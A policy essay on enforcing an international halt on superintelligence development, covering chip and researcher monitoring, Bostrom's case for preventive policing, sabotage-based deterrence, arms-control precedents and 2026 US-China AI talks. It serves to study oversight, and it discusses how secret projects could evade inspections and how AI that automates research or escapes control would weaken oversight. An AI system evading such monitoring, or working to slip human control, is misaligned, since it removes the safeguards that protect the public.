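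Inspectors could enforce part of the ban through their checks on training. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of restricted research. Nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP, which is a serious gap because the experiments behind the Transformer took less than half a percent of that. A team could make an equally important discovery without chip inspectors noticing, so the ban would depend on knowing what researchers were working on.

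### Keeping track of researchers

Under the draft treaty, every state would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them which research is restricted and punishes violations. The agency would also give researchers a secure way to report restricted discoveries they made by accident. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe, and raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all intellectual tasks) as a crime against humanity.

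American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, perhaps with an observer from the person's own government. They would track where these people worked, and place auditors in organisations whose projects were hard to distinguish from restricted research. How intrusive this became would depend on how many people it covered.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
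|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the industry |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 contributors named by six developers, plus an allowance for others |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Staff numbers at ten companies |
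| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of AI software sites and online courses |

Keeping track of the first two groups looks feasible. David Luan, who led an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge budget to build a frontier model. If a government recruited many of them for a secret project, others would probably notice that they had disappeared from public work.

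But these people are the most likely to invent new methods, and a small group may only need to apply old ones. If published methods become good enough to train a dangerous model on a few chips, the builders could come from the last row of the table. A register of 5,000 elite researchers would not include them, and one that did, with ten million people on it, would hardly be narrower than ordinary mass surveillance.

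Governments could also offer other work to the many AI specialists who would lose their jobs under a research ban. In 1994, several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, so that they had less reason to sell their skills. A similar programme might make AI specialists less likely to join a secret project.

The treaty would protect whistleblowers too. Employees, suppliers, officials and researchers could report violations anonymously, and secrecy clauses in their contracts would not bind them. Other states would offer them and their families asylum. The treaty's text does not promise them money. Scher and colleagues mention payments as an option, but warn that governments may see them as rewards for citizens who betray their own country.

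Barnett points out that researchers could move to a state that refuses to cooperate, and that governments may keep inspectors out of classified programmes. Scher and colleagues admit that intelligence agencies might miss a few researchers using ordinary hardware to pursue an unusual approach to AI. The system is therefore more likely to catch a large project than a small one, unless someone in the small project reveals it.

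### When AI systems can do the research

Tracking researchers works only if research needs skilled people, whom officials can find through their employers, colleagues and home addresses. Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at people would be far less effective if AI systems could automate the work. If five engineers ran a hundred copies of a system that can do research, officials could interview every known AI researcher in the country without meeting anyone involved. A group that small is also unlikely to produce a whistleblower. If each member had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that anyone reported it that year would be about 5%.

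The authorities would then have to monitor inference as well as training. They could look for prohibited work, such as AI research or weapon design, or check that chips ran only approved models. Looking for prohibited work is more intrusive, because software would have to examine what people asked their models to do. Many AI companies already screen requests for signs of biological weapons, but someone running a model at home does not expect anyone else to read the conversation.

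Checking for approved models reveals less about the user. But it helps only if the approved models can't do dangerous research themselves and the authorities can find the chips running unapproved models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that any existing model could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. A year later, Barnett listed the race to automate AI research among the trends that could end governments' ability to restrain AI.

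### Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

In the extreme case, a dangerous technology requires nothing that a government can ration. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, contains the best-known argument about what would follow. It covers all technologies, with AI as only one example.

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to cause a nuclear explosion, using a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government could try to ban nuclear physics, but the physicists it threw out of work would wonder what the danger was, and some would figure it out. It could try to confiscate all the glass, but plenty would remain, and sooner or later someone would destroy a city.

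He calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features:

1. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve serious problems of cooperation between states.
3. People and states have very varied motives, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

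The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of this condition. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

The danger from small groups depends on how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one success anywhere would be enough to destroy it.

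He considers several solutions. Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and itself a disaster. Deterrence fails against people who don't care what happens to them. Reducing the number of such people helps less than one might expect, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then makes a difference only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. The chance of that is log 2 / log 1,000,000, or about 5%.

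Bostrom therefore concludes that a general defence would require preventive policing effective enough for states to detect and stop anyone who began to prepare an attack. It would also require strong global governance, because a state that refused to police its citizens could shelter an attacker who threatened everybody.

He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global output if it cost $140 per person per year. Encryption would give little protection, since the cameras could see what people typed. Such a system could detect somebody training a model on a home computer, which none of the chip controls in the draft treaty could do.

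Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says he has left out most of the arguments against surveillance and world government, and he doesn't judge whether they would be desirable overall. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for laboratory staff and closer scrutiny of buyers of sensitive equipment. These could help for several years while a new technology still needed specialist skills or equipment.

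The argument applies to AI only if small groups become able to cause devastation with widely available hardware. Restricting materials is a weak defence against a bomb made of glass and metal, but restricting chips can still work against models that need thousands of them.

### Missed groups and false alarms

Even very good policing can miss somebody. Suppose that 20 groups independently try to build a dangerous system, and that the police catch each with probability 0.95. The chance that they catch all 20 is

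0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

so at least one group succeeds with a probability of 64%. For a 90% chance of catching them all, the police would need to catch each group with a probability of about 0.995. If there were 100 groups, even that would give only about a 60% chance.

The police would also suspect innocent people. Suppose software screens a million people, roughly the number who work for the main AI hardware companies, and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, or about 10,000 people. If the million include 100 real plotters and the software flags 95 of them, there are about 105 innocent suspects for every plotter it flags. Bostrom thinks that after attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Few people would accept that ratio before any attack, when the policing would do the most good.

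A second check could reduce the number of innocent suspects. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would leave about 100 innocent people and 90 plotters as suspects. But the police would miss ten plotters instead of five. The mistakes also probably wouldn't be independent, because both checks might flag a student who buys several graphics cards and reads papers on efficient training.

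These figures are invented, but the trade-off is real. If the police flag more people, they miss fewer plotters and harass more innocent people. How many misses a society can tolerate depends on how much harm one successful group could do.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Bostrom mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, as a well-resourced group that would have become much more dangerous if weapons had been easier to make. It sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks it would probably have used them.

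Police failed to stop the group even after it had killed people. In June 1994, members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight. Detectives focused on a local man who had reported the attack and whose wife was among the victims. Nine months later, the group released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

Aum Shinrikyo still fell far short of its aims. It had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but no one is known to have died from its attempted biological attacks. In 1993, it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was one that veterinarians use to vaccinate animals. The sarin in its subway attack was impure, and the attackers released it by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas.

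The police had many opportunities to notice Aum, a large group that bought land, equipment and chemicals and ran its own factory. A handful of people with a computer would give them far fewer. Aum's failures also suggest that a lack of practical skill can be a bigger obstacle than a lack of money or intent. An AI system that could correct a novice's mistakes would reduce that obstacle. One group's failures are limited evidence, though, and a more careful group might have done better with the same resources.

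### Replies to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, responded to an early version of Bostrom's argument. He doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable to small groups, and he warns against relying too much on governance. If he is right about the trend, universal surveillance would do harm without removing much danger. However, Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a steady trend, because one sufficiently bad invention would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

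The astronomer Milan Ćirković gives a different reply in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He objects that Bostrom treats inventions almost like balls drawn at random from an urn. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so researchers could map the possibilities and identify the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. Ćirković compares such researchers to a good mechanic, who can repair a car without watching every part because he knows which parts are likely to fail.

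Such a map would make surveillance more selective, but it may be hard to draw for AI because a model's abilities are difficult to predict before training. A public map could also show attackers where to look.

Ćirković's second objection is that surveillance could create some of the attackers it is meant to stop. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards kill her father during China's Cultural Revolution, loses her faith in humanity and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which intrusive policing radicalises more people and governments respond with still more policing.

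A novel can't show how common this effect is, and Ćirković gives no figures. The effect would matter most if a single extra attacker could cause a catastrophe, but governments would then also feel the most pressure to watch everyone. Ćirković accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in that case. He presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and wants governments to try them first.

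### The cost to liberty

People who watch others for signs of dangerous research can also watch them for signs of dissent. Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone. People who thought they were always being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A bad world government could be especially hard to remove, because no other country would remain to show that a different system worked better.

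Scher and colleagues accept that their proposals for tracking researchers and centralising chips could help authoritarians. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This argument applies only if the company could control the superintelligence, which they think is unlikely with present methods. Their main argument for accepting the risk to liberty is therefore the danger of extinction, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has much less reason to agree.

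Research could suffer long before a government became authoritarian. The draft treaty bans work that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, and scientists will disagree about what that includes. A method that lets a hospital train a model on fewer scans might also make general-purpose models cheaper. Faced with severe penalties, many researchers would avoid any work that might fall under the ban, and universities might stop teaching it. Scher and colleagues hope to limit the damage to other fields but concede that the restrictions on AI research might have to be somewhat broad.

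Earlier attempts to restrict research had mixed results. Scher and colleagues cite American arms-export rules, which hindered private work on cryptography until 1996, though Bostrom calls the government's efforts to block strong encryption unsuccessful. Biologists had more success with voluntary limits. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed to avoid certain especially dangerous experiments with genes. That precedent is less encouraging for AI, because AI researchers don't agree on what is dangerous.

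Watching chips instead of people is one way to reduce the intrusion. Barnett suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and letting them rent computing power from large data centres instead. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to visit, and most researchers could keep working without having to explain what they are doing. But renting gives researchers less privacy than owning chips, and less independence, because the cloud company or a government can cut off their access. This approach would also stop working if ordinary graphics cards became powerful enough to build dangerous AI.

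Technical safeguards could limit what the watchers learn. Bostrom describes "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use a surveillance system, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. For example, a system might reveal that a cluster had exceeded its limit but withhold the owner's name until a court approved. Bostrom thinks such a system might be feasible but says whether it would work in practice needs more study. A government that controlled all the bodies could remove the safeguards.

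The remaining reply is to act while building a dangerous system still takes many chips. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research now so that governments never have reason to inspect home computers. Bostrom adds that a surveillance system built calmly, with safeguards, could be less dangerous than one that frightened governments build in a crisis. He suggests that states could develop the system in advance and leave most of it unused, but admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on.

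Acting early also means imposing restrictions before anyone knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. Barnett argues that there may be no clear warning before control becomes impossible, so waiting for better evidence is also risky. The same uncertainty makes it hard to say when the restrictions could safely end, and a government that wanted to keep its new powers could always claim that the danger had not passed.

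## Agreements between states

Even if a government stops its own companies from building dangerous AI, it can't stop companies in a rival country. Export controls may slow those companies, but a state that makes its own chips or smuggles in foreign ones can carry on. The cautious country could then face a dangerous system built by its rival.

### How long a lone pause would last

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would give about six months before Chinese developers caught up. This fits fairly well with most comparisons from 2026, which put the best Chinese models three to seven months behind the best American ones. The real lead may be longer, because public tests can understate it. During a pause, Chinese developers would also have no newer American models to learn from, so they might match the paused models quickly and then advance more slowly.

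The estimate that the next actor is a couple of years behind is harder to check. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports President Trump's suggestion in November 2026 that no other country was close to the United States and China. Suppose both countries stop, and a third tries to match Grok 4 within two years by waiting a year for better methods and then training for a year. If the compute needed has fallen sixfold by the time training starts, the run takes 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 6,700 H100s. If it has fallen only threefold, the run takes about 13,400. At the 2025 price, the chips would cost roughly $210 million or $420 million. Many governments could afford that, so two years is plausible if they can get the chips and the engineers. Progress might slow once the leaders had stopped, which would give the rest of the world more time.

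### The most detailed draft treaty

Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to cover every country. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council that other states could join later. The council would need consensus to act, and a technical body under it would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

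The need for consensus is a weakness if training AI keeps taking less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year and the council disagreed for two years about lowering the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. Developers could then legally build models as capable as those that would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP two years earlier, which is more than GPT-4 took. The treaty's ban on research into better methods is supposed to prevent this.

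Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal but closely supervised. The developer would submit all its code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors would be on site, and either group could withhold approval. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology, even from the 10^24 limit.

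The rules for chips are stricter than anything governments have tried so far:

- Within 120 days, states would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites and give the technical body a list of them.
- They would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.
- Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.
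- If inspectors couldn't tell whether a data centre was obeying the rules, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

Owners would keep their hardware, but a university with 100 chips might have to move them to a large data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this onerous because cloud customers already work this way. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Intelligence agencies probably know where the largest data centres are, but governments would also have to find smuggled chips that investigators have failed to trace for years.

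States that stayed out of an agreement would struggle to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could buy chips and keep running existing models, which would give reluctant states a reason to join. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not sign as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, yet accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement that includes the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

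If a state went ahead anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and then use other means to disrupt the project. Those means would presumably include force, since Scher and colleagues compare the danger from a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange.

### Testing the limits

The 16-chip limit enforces the ban on single training runs above 10^24 FLOP reasonably well, but it does almost nothing to enforce supervision of runs above 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s need two to five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, depending on the assumptions about their speed, though separate clusters could still combine secretly. The same 16 chips need only 7 to 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so someone with that many unmonitored chips could carry out between 20 and 50 such runs a year without any inspector knowing.

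The limits offer less protection against a member state that expels the inspectors, because it would still have its large data centres. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records could pass 10^24 FLOP in under half an hour and repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days. The other members would therefore have about ten days to respond, or longer if a dangerous system took more compute than Grok 4.

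Arms-control experts call this interval the breakout time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it might be a decade or more if governments destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them. They prefer to keep the chips because people benefit from existing models, and they rely instead on monitoring and a willingness to act quickly. To limit the danger, the council could cap the number of new chips each year. The treaty would also concentrate chips in fewer places, where other states could disable them more easily.

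### What the treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of their proposal. The world would give up the benefits of more capable AI, and the United States its lead. Industry and financial markets would lose money, inspections could leak sensitive information, and governments could misuse the controls.

These costs could continue for decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions include an AI safety research field with a years-long record of solving problems, agreement that its methods work, and strong protection against misuse. They accept that a pause of, say, five years might substantially reduce the risk, but doubt it would be enough.

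Their case depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A government that puts the risk at 0.1% could reasonably reject decades of restrictions, unless it wanted them for other reasons, such as preventing mass unemployment or a destabilising arms race.

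Since no government is ready to sign, Scher and colleagues also describe a version introduced in stages, starting with measures that build confidence and make AI projects more transparent. Arms control has often developed this way. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests, for example, left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect.

### Capping how models run

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limiting the computing power used to run AI models as well as to train them. Aguirre is concerned about AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. The limit on training would keep such a system from becoming too powerful, and the limit on running it would keep it from thinking and acting too fast for people to supervise.

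The second cap addresses a gap in the other treaty, which mostly allows existing models to keep running. Allowing this is safe only while none of those models can do dangerous research. If one can, limiting how fast it runs would reduce the damage, though an actor with a copy could run it on several sets of chips at once.

Aguirre would enforce the caps by law and through security features in the chips, like those in modern phones. Most chips already in use lack such features, and developing and distributing new ones could take five to eight years. He would therefore begin with closer oversight and legal liability, which a country can introduce alone. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be liable for any harm regardless of fault, while makers of more limited tools would get some protection from lawsuits. Liability could discourage companies that fear bankruptcy, but it would have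 little effect on a foreign government or a group that doesn't expect to appear in court.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that voluntary pauses can stop the AI race, and propose deterrence instead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the principle that no nuclear power dares attack another because both would be destroyed.

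If one state seems about to build a superintelligence, its rivals are in danger, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, either secretly, for example by corrupting a training run, or openly, by attacking a data centre. Since each state would expect this, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

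They suggest that states make the threat of sabotage less dangerous by telling each other in advance which steps would follow which provocations, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. They don't expect sabotage to stop terrorists, who need only a few chips or a stolen model, so they combine it with chip tracking, protection of model weights and safeguards on AI services.

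A deterrent like this has an advantage over a treaty because states don't have to sign anything. But it works only if they can monitor their rivals' AI projects and roughly agree on how far is too far. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining these thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the problems with no purely technical solution. Progress towards superintelligence is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack because it is gradual, and the decisive advance might be a better method, which satellites cannot detect. Destroying a data centre also leaves intact any copies of a model that are already stored elsewhere.

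*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that it risks military escalation. If projects became so well protected that hackers and spies could no longer disrupt them, only the threat of a missile strike would remain, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. A state under such a threat might also hide its data centres or finish its project sooner. Better security, which would keep model weights away from small groups, could therefore make relations between large states more dangerous.

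A state may not act on its threat even if it fears a rival's success. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They didn't do it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### Why a state might cheat

Suppose a state that has signed a treaty considers a secret project. Let p be the chance that other states discover the project and stop it in time, G the gain if it succeeds and L the loss if it fails. Cheating pays if

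(1 − p) × G > p × L

which is the same as p < G / (G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter the state. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be 90%.

Leaders who expect an enormous prize are therefore very hard to deter. Frudd reports that Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. The draft treaty is based on the opposite view, that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it, which makes G negative. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat even if nobody was watching. But it might still want a more limited system, and it couldn't be sure that its rivals believed it too. The treaty would need stronger verification the more governments disagreed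 about the danger.

Military and intelligence sites would be the hardest to check. Many have more than 16 H100-equivalents for work unrelated to AI, and their owners don't want foreigners inside. Scher and colleagues would allow different rules there, with more automatic monitoring and less access for people. They concede that other states may find such exceptions unfair. A government that wanted to cheat would also know to put its secret project at one of these sites.

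An inspector who reads a company's code and data to confirm that a training run is legal may also learn how to train a better model, and the treaty gives this access to the two countries most likely to exploit it. The rules would forbid inspectors to take storage devices away, but an inspector can remember a short idea. The declared list would also show rivals where every large cluster is and what it contains. This information would help them plan an attack as much as it would help them enforce the treaty, so a state that feared sabotage would be tempted to leave something off the list.

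States outside the coalition could build dangerous AI openly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea left. The world has survived this for decades, but if one superintelligence could end civilisation, an AI treaty with the same record would be a failure.

### What earlier treaties caught and missed

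The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects more than 700 nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It uses over 1,400 cameras and has placed more than 23,000 seals to show whether anyone has moved nuclear material. These methods work well at sites that governments have declared. But in the 1980s, the agency's inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre without discovering a large secret weapons programme, part of which was at the same complex. The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997, the agency approved stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared material in states that accept the rules.

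Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how an individual could weaken such controls. In the 1970s he took designs for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from the Netherlands and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It ordered parts from ordinary engineering firms, including one in Malaysia, and shipped them through Dubai. Libya was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but spies rather than inspectors exposed its weapons programme. In October 2003, American and British intelligence helped stop a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up the programme two months later.

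Investigators found the network through its physical goods, since a centrifuge contains many precise parts that somebody has to make and ship. Its information was harder to recover. Investigators later found electronic copies of weapon designs on members' computers but couldn't establish who else had them. Under an AI treaty, hardware would likewise be easier to track than information. Shipments of chips leave records and sometimes lead to arrests, while a copied model or training method may leave no trace.

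Biological weapons were even easier to hide. The 1972 convention banned them but did not provide for inspections. A state could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its programme, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and foreign experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

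This record is discouraging for anyone who relies on whistleblowers. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If 20,000 of them could have exposed it and one did so in 15 years, the chance per person was one in 300,000 a year. At that rate, a secret AI project with 200 staff would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposure in a given year. With the 1% chance per person assumed earlier, the project's chance of exposure would be 87%. The Soviet case is extreme because few employees could travel abroad and most probably knew only their own part of the work. An AI project in a more open country would leak sooner, but a government that wanted to cheat could copy the Soviet methods.

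Missile inspections were much more successful. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) each limited themselves to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. They told each other where their weapons were and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Each side shared almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. The hosts could cover a missile's warheads while inspectors counted them, so the inspectors learned the number but not the design. An earlier treaty let inspectors weigh trucks leaving a missile factory, and sometimes X-ray them, without entering the factory.

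Both sides knew what they were counting and could observe much of it by satellite. The two sides could also tolerate small errors, because sixty hidden warheads would have been 1% of the limit and would not have changed the balance of power. By contrast, 1% of a country's AI chips might be enough for a dangerous project. The inspections lasted only as long as both sides wanted them, and Russia suspended its participation in a successor treaty, New START, in 2023.

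The table compares what these treaties tried to control with two parts of the AI problem.

| | Missiles | Nuclear material | Biological weapons | Large training runs | Copied models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are large sites necessary? | Yes | Usually | No | Yes, for now | No |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes | Yes | Hardly | They can count the chips | No |
| Does it depend on scarce goods? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
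| Does the equipment have everyday uses? | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Usually |

Large training runs resemble nuclear material in most respects, except that almost every AI data centre has legitimate work to do. Copied models are closer to biological weapons, since one sample can supply many users and the equipment doesn't look suspicious. If training takes less compute each year, the problem will become less like controlling nuclear material and more like controlling biological weapons. An early treaty could therefore borrow much from nuclear inspections, while a late one would have to learn mainly from the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

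### Talks between the United States and China

Neither the US nor China is negotiating anything like the draft treaty. When Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi urged safeguards on AI and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected a new dialogue on the subject to meet by November.

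Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its aims on 10 November. The two sides would warn each other directly of serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These are modest steps, but a warning channel could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Shared testing methods might also help the two governments agree on which abilities are dangerous, and any limit would be hard to negotiate without that agreement.

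Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a dispute over new American chip restrictions. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let it act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. In its account, China says that AI should remain under human control but mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

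The understanding between Trump and Xi covers how armies use AI, so even if both sides honour it, it puts no limit on what anyone may build. It extends a promise Xi made with President Biden in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent saw no conflict between the new agreement and the race for better AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says America's technological lead is its best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

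Trump's statements on regulation are mixed. At the Shenzhen summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Afterwards he told an interviewer that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and announced that they had agreed on some joint guardrails. He also ruled out regulations that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, which the draft treaty might well do.

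Xi talks more readily about international rules, but he also wants AI to spread. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes his calls for countries to use open-source AI and his proposal for an open-source community among the BRICS group of emerging economies. He presents this as a way to keep poorer countries from depending on expensive Western systems. Promoting open-source AI this way would be hard to reconcile with a treaty meant to limit how many actors have capable models.

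In the United States, the government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord might improve safety at those companies, but it has no legal force and doesn't bind anyone abroad.

Some American politicians want much more than the two presidents have discussed. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, a position closer to the draft treaty. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the sabotage strategy and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang doubts that people could keep control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are.

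Trump and Xi's next meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expected them to deal with tariff cuts and a trade truce there. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

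## How long controls hold and what the delay is worth

A government that rejects a treaty today might want one later but no longer be able to enforce it. Barnett lists 15 developments that would make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | Cheating the monitoring |
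| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI that need less training compute | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Creating one; releasing one; releasing one that runs itself | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; shifts in world power | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The political pathways could stop governments from acting even if every technical control worked. As businesses and armies come to rely on AI, restraining it becomes more disruptive, and people who like their AI assistants may oppose limits. AI companies can also use their growing wealth to lobby. Barnett cites a case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. The United States and China could now each bring their allies into an agreement. An agreement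 would be harder to reach if more countries became important in AI, and probably impossible if the United States and China went to war.

### How one failure leads to another

Barnett marks which pathways could directly cause others and which would only make others worse. Eight of the other 14 could directly cause the creation of a dangerous model: all three hardware failures, distributed training, algorithmic progress, new kinds of AI, refusal of inspections and shifts in world power. Once the model exists, somebody may release it. The model also weakens restrictions on research, because it may be able to do the research itself. If those restrictions fail, training gets cheaper and easier to distribute, which makes the next dangerous model easier to build.

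Even reversible failures can do permanent damage. If a state refuses inspections for two years and later allows them, any training methods its researchers published in the meantime will still be available. Preparations for a treaty could also backfire, because states that expect a ban might stockpile chips before it starts.

The ratings are Barnett's judgments, and he gives no probabilities or dates. Governments can sometimes still limit a development that he rates "almost impossible to reverse". They can't undo algorithmic progress, for example, but they could slow further progress, though from a worse starting point. This may not help once someone has created a dangerous model, because one copy may be enough to cause the harm.

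### Acting without a warning

Barnett concedes that he can't identify a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model could set off dangerous progress by doing AI research. He concludes that governments should act early. He wants them to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring technology, make developers report what their models can do, and start exchanging information with rivals, but he doesn't ask them to halt AI now.

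Early action is worthwhile if

cost < q × d × V

where q is the chance that governments will later want to restrain AI, d is how much acting now raises the chance that they still can, and V is the value of being able to. Suppose q is 20%, d is 10 percentage points and V is $10 trillion. Early measures are then worth up to $200 billion. If q is only 1%, they are worth up to $10 billion.

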